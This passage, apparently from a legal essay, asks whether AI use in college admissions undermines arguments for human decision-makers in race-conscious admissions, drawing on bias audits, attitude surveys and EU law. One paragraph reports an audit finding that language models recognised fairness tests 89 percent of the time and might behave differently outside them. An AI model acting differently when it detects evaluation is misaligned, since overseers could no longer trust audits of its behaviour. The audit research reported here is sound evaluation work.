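Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a math test. Participants earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each test-taker's sex, age and education, and an average score from similar people. That average included both men and women for some participants and only the test-taker's own sex for others.

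Participants who saw the combined averages guessed that men had done better, when in fact women had. Those who saw separate averages made guesses with no detectable gap between men and women overall. But separate averages increased the gap in guesses about men and women of the same age and education, from little difference to one in women's favor. The results are preliminary and concern sex and mathematics, not race and admissions, but they count against treating a human reviewer as a safeguard in itself. A university that hides race from its software but not from its staff may leave the staff's mistaken beliefs uncorrected.

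### A neutral model instead

An institution could also keep race out of both the model and the review by adopting a preference for low-wealth applicants, chosen for its racial effect. The model would then return the same decision if an applicant's race were changed, and anyone who inspected it would find a weight for wealth but none for race.

Under Justice Kennedy's reasoning about school attendance zones, this is easier to accept than a committee that looks at each applicant's race. The argument for a human decision-maker then fails even if its premises are true, because there are other ways to keep race from visibly deciding someone's case.

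A software team that compares ten models' results by race creates a record that a plaintiff can request. Ho and Xiang warn that a court may treat a model as affirmative action if its inputs are simply proxies for race. The Justice Department still objects to some race-neutral admissions criteria on that ground, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A race-neutral model can therefore provoke the same suspicion as a racial preference once its designers' purpose becomes public.

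A college could acquire such a preference by accident. *Rich Dad, Poor Lad* (2025), an audit of language models judging college applications, found that they strongly favored applicants who were the first in their families to attend college or had their application fee waived. Because income and parents' education differ by race, a college that relied on one of these models would probably change the racial makeup of its class without deciding to.

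### Individual judgment as a reason for a person

Milder anticlassification suggests a different argument for a human decision-maker. If government must treat applicants as individuals, perhaps a person has to consider each one, because a model cannot. A model judges an applicant by what happened to other people with similar records, which resembles the Los Angeles pension department's reasoning about women.

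This argument does not depend on secrecy, because an admissions reader could publish exactly how much race had counted and still have given the applicant the attention she was due. It also applies far beyond affirmative action, since a white applicant to a college that ignores race has the same claim to individual judgment. The two arguments therefore support different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hiding race's role (antibalkanization) | Individual judgment (milder anticlassification) |
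|---|---|---|
| A model weighs race and a person approves every score | Unacceptable if outsiders can rerun the model | Unacceptable, since nobody considered the file |
| A person reads the file and gives race an unstated weight | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A person reads the file and explains what race contributed | Doubtful | Acceptable |
| A neutral model decides with no human reader | Usually acceptable | Unacceptable |

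The weak point of the second argument is that people generalize too. An admissions reader who admires a student for holding a job through high school is relying on what such jobs usually show about a person. Eidelson holds that respecting someone means giving reasonable weight to relevant evidence of their choices. A language model can consider an essay about those choices, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired reader would.

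Eidelson's test for respect mostly concerns how a decision-maker uses evidence. If that is the right test, whether a person must decide depends on whether people or software use the evidence better. The answer could differ between colleges and change as models improve. One could object that respect is an attitude, which software doesn't have, but an applicant can't observe a human reader's attitude either.

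### Language models in admissions offices

Universities have begun to use software for part of this reading. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, each with four short essays. Two people used to score every essay. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI reader now score each one on a 12-point scale, and a second person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points. The limit was four points when both readers were human. People still make every final decision, and Virginia Tech (2025) said its researchers would monitor the system closely.

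The AI reader can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person averages two minutes on each, according to Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. The university expected the AI reader to save at least 8,000 hours. At two minutes per essay, human readers are also unlikely to give every one long and sympathetic thought.

Such a system limits how far a person can quietly favor an applicant. If the AI reader gives Robin's essay an 8, the human reader can give it a 10 without a second opinion, but an 11 would require one. The university introduced this rule for consistency, but it also limits any unstated credit for race. The rule can't catch a preference that both readers share, and the model may have picked up earlier readers' habits because it was trained partly on past applicants' essays.

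Other colleges use AI differently. Gecker reports that a chatbot at the California Institute of Technology interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty review the recordings. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out things an admissions officer should consider, such as a parent's death. The officer still decides, but the software influences what the officer notices. If a summary left out Robin's account of the counselor, the officer might never know to give credit for it. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (January 2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI for essays and transcripts.

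Applicants may also resent the software itself. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received many complaints in early 2025 after its student newspaper reported that AI was evaluating the grammar and style of applicants' essays. The university then updated its website to explain that trained people evaluate every application. Someone who wants to avoid division might therefore prefer a human reader for reasons unrelated to race.

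On September 7, 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, how widely colleges use AI in admissions and how they check that it treats applicants impartially. In its letter, the committee mentioned reports that some schools use AI to make final decisions or are considering doing so.

### Audits of race in AI screening

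Most recent audits of language models concern hiring, and their results have changed quickly. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points, approving only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

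Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a racial or ethnic difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any racial effect they found.

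Their audit also found that when the comparison was obvious, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, even without a list of answers to choose from. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it, which is another reason to doubt that rerunning a language model reveals how race affected the decision in a real case. This concern is weaker for the disguised versions, which the models seldom recognized as tests.

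Nguyen and Tan's study is more relevant because it tested admissions, but both of its models are small and old by current standards. One of them, Gemma 2B, admitted applicants with white names at a rate about 15 percentage points higher than applicants with Black names. Instructing the model not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6 on a scale of 0 to 50. When the prompt said that affirmative action should not affect the decision, the model rejected every applicant.

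A preference that nobody chose is a hard case for antibalkanization. An employer that used the model with the 3.01-point gap would have favored Black applicants unintentionally, and neither the employer nor the applicants would have known. If only what people see matters, the harm would have begun when Gao and colleagues published the figure. Under anticlassification, the earlier model's preference for white names and the later one's preference for Black names are both wrong from the first application.

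### Attitudes to affirmative algorithms

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how people react to software that openly favors certain groups. It reports two experiments with 1,193 US residents, one about hiring and one about bail. In the hiring experiment, everyone read about an algorithm that recommends candidates for interviews. Some then read that it favored historically marginalized groups among people with similar qualifications (an "affirmative" algorithm, in the study's term). Others read that it favored privileged groups, and others that it treated all groups equally. A control group read nothing about how it treated groups.

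| Hiring algorithm compared with the affirmative one | Difference in rated fairness (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Treated all groups equally | 1.22 higher |
| Control, with nothing said about groups | 0.55 higher |
| Favored privileged groups | 0.90 lower |

The comparison with the control group is the closest thing to a test of disclosure. Participants who knew about the preference rated the algorithm as less fair than those who didn't, as antibalkanization predicts. Their support was also 0.34 points lower on a scale from −3 to 3, but not significantly so, and disclosure doesn't seem to have turned people sharply against the algorithm.

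Reactions to the hiring algorithm also varied with political views. Each step toward the liberal end of a five-point scale raised support for the affirmative algorithm by 0.41 points relative to the control, or about 1.6 points from one end to the other. In the bail experiment, participants on average rated the affirmative algorithm as negatively as the one that favored privileged groups, and white participants rated it lower than others did. Explaining past discrimination made no significant difference in either experiment, which is some evidence against the theory that proof of past wrongs makes people accept an open preference.

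Lima and colleagues did not include a human decision-maker, so their experiments can't show whether people would accept the same preference more readily from a person. They also did not state how much weight the preference carried or tell participants that they themselves had lost a job. The vignette said only that the algorithm "was found to be" favoring a group, which sounds more like an exposé than a policy announcement.

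### What would go unmeasured

A right to a human decision would also make bias harder to find, including bias against the people affirmative action is meant to help. Suppose an admissions office admits half its applicants and wants to know whether its readers favor one group by 2 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, the office would need to give its readers about 9,800 invented files from each group. If each file contained four essays and took eight minutes to read, the test would take roughly 2,600 hours, and the readers would have to believe the files were real. A college could run the same files through a language model in an afternoon and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

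Measurement also makes correction possible. Developers who find a gap can change the training data or the prediction target and check the result the same day. A university can train its staff, but it may need years of decisions to learn whether the training worked.

Human vagueness might not justify this loss even if it prevented serious conflict, because not measuring decisions protects every kind of bias equally. A reader who marks down essays about racism is as hard to detect as one who gives Robin unstated credit, and antibalkanization is supposed to address the resentment of applicants who were marked down too. Whether anyone who uses a model will publish its audit results is a separate question.

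### The right in general, and in Europe

In a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq considered whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or on harm to people other than the one being judged. He concluded that none of these justified it. He thought concerns about discrimination usually call instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." A model is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that among people it gives a 70 percent chance of finishing a degree, about 70 percent finish.

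Antibalkanization belongs with the last of Huq's four justifications, because it concerns harm to relations between groups. But his remedy depends on knowing how a model's results differ by race, and the argument for a human decision-maker would require suppressing that knowledge. Without it, one can't check whether the model is equally well calibrated for Black and white applicants.

European law already contains a limited right to a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use data about race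 face tighter limits.

A nominal reviewer does not satisfy the article. European regulators' guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Ho and Xiang make a similar point about reviewers who merely approve scores, but the regulation uses human review for a different purpose. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, so the review is meant to help them challenge a decision, not to keep them from understanding it.

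The same court had earlier developed its own version of individualized consideration in cases about preferences for women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in the city of Bremen that gave a woman priority over an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented, because the priority was absolute and unconditional. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule that made an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance in his favor. The court required an objective assessment of every candidate that took account of all the criteria specific to that person. *Badeck* (2000) upheld flexible targets in the state of Hesse on similar grounds.

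*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. A Swedish regulation required universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex to a better-qualified rival, unless the difference in qualifications was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The court ruled against the regulation, partly because the selection method did not assess the candidates' particular situations. The court also said that the criteria for comparing candidates must be "transparent and amenable to review."

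The Michigan decisions combined individual consideration with concealment of the preference, and these cases separate the two. European employers had to consider each candidate individually, but the preference was written into public law, and a man who lost a tie could know that his sex had decided it. The tradeoff was that the preferences were small, often only a tiebreak between equally qualified candidates. The cases are evidence that individual consideration doesn't require concealment, since the court required employers to consider candidates individually and didn't allow the criteria for comparing them to be secret. However, the cases are about sex, and they don't show that open preferences caused less resentment in Germany than hidden ones did in Michigan.
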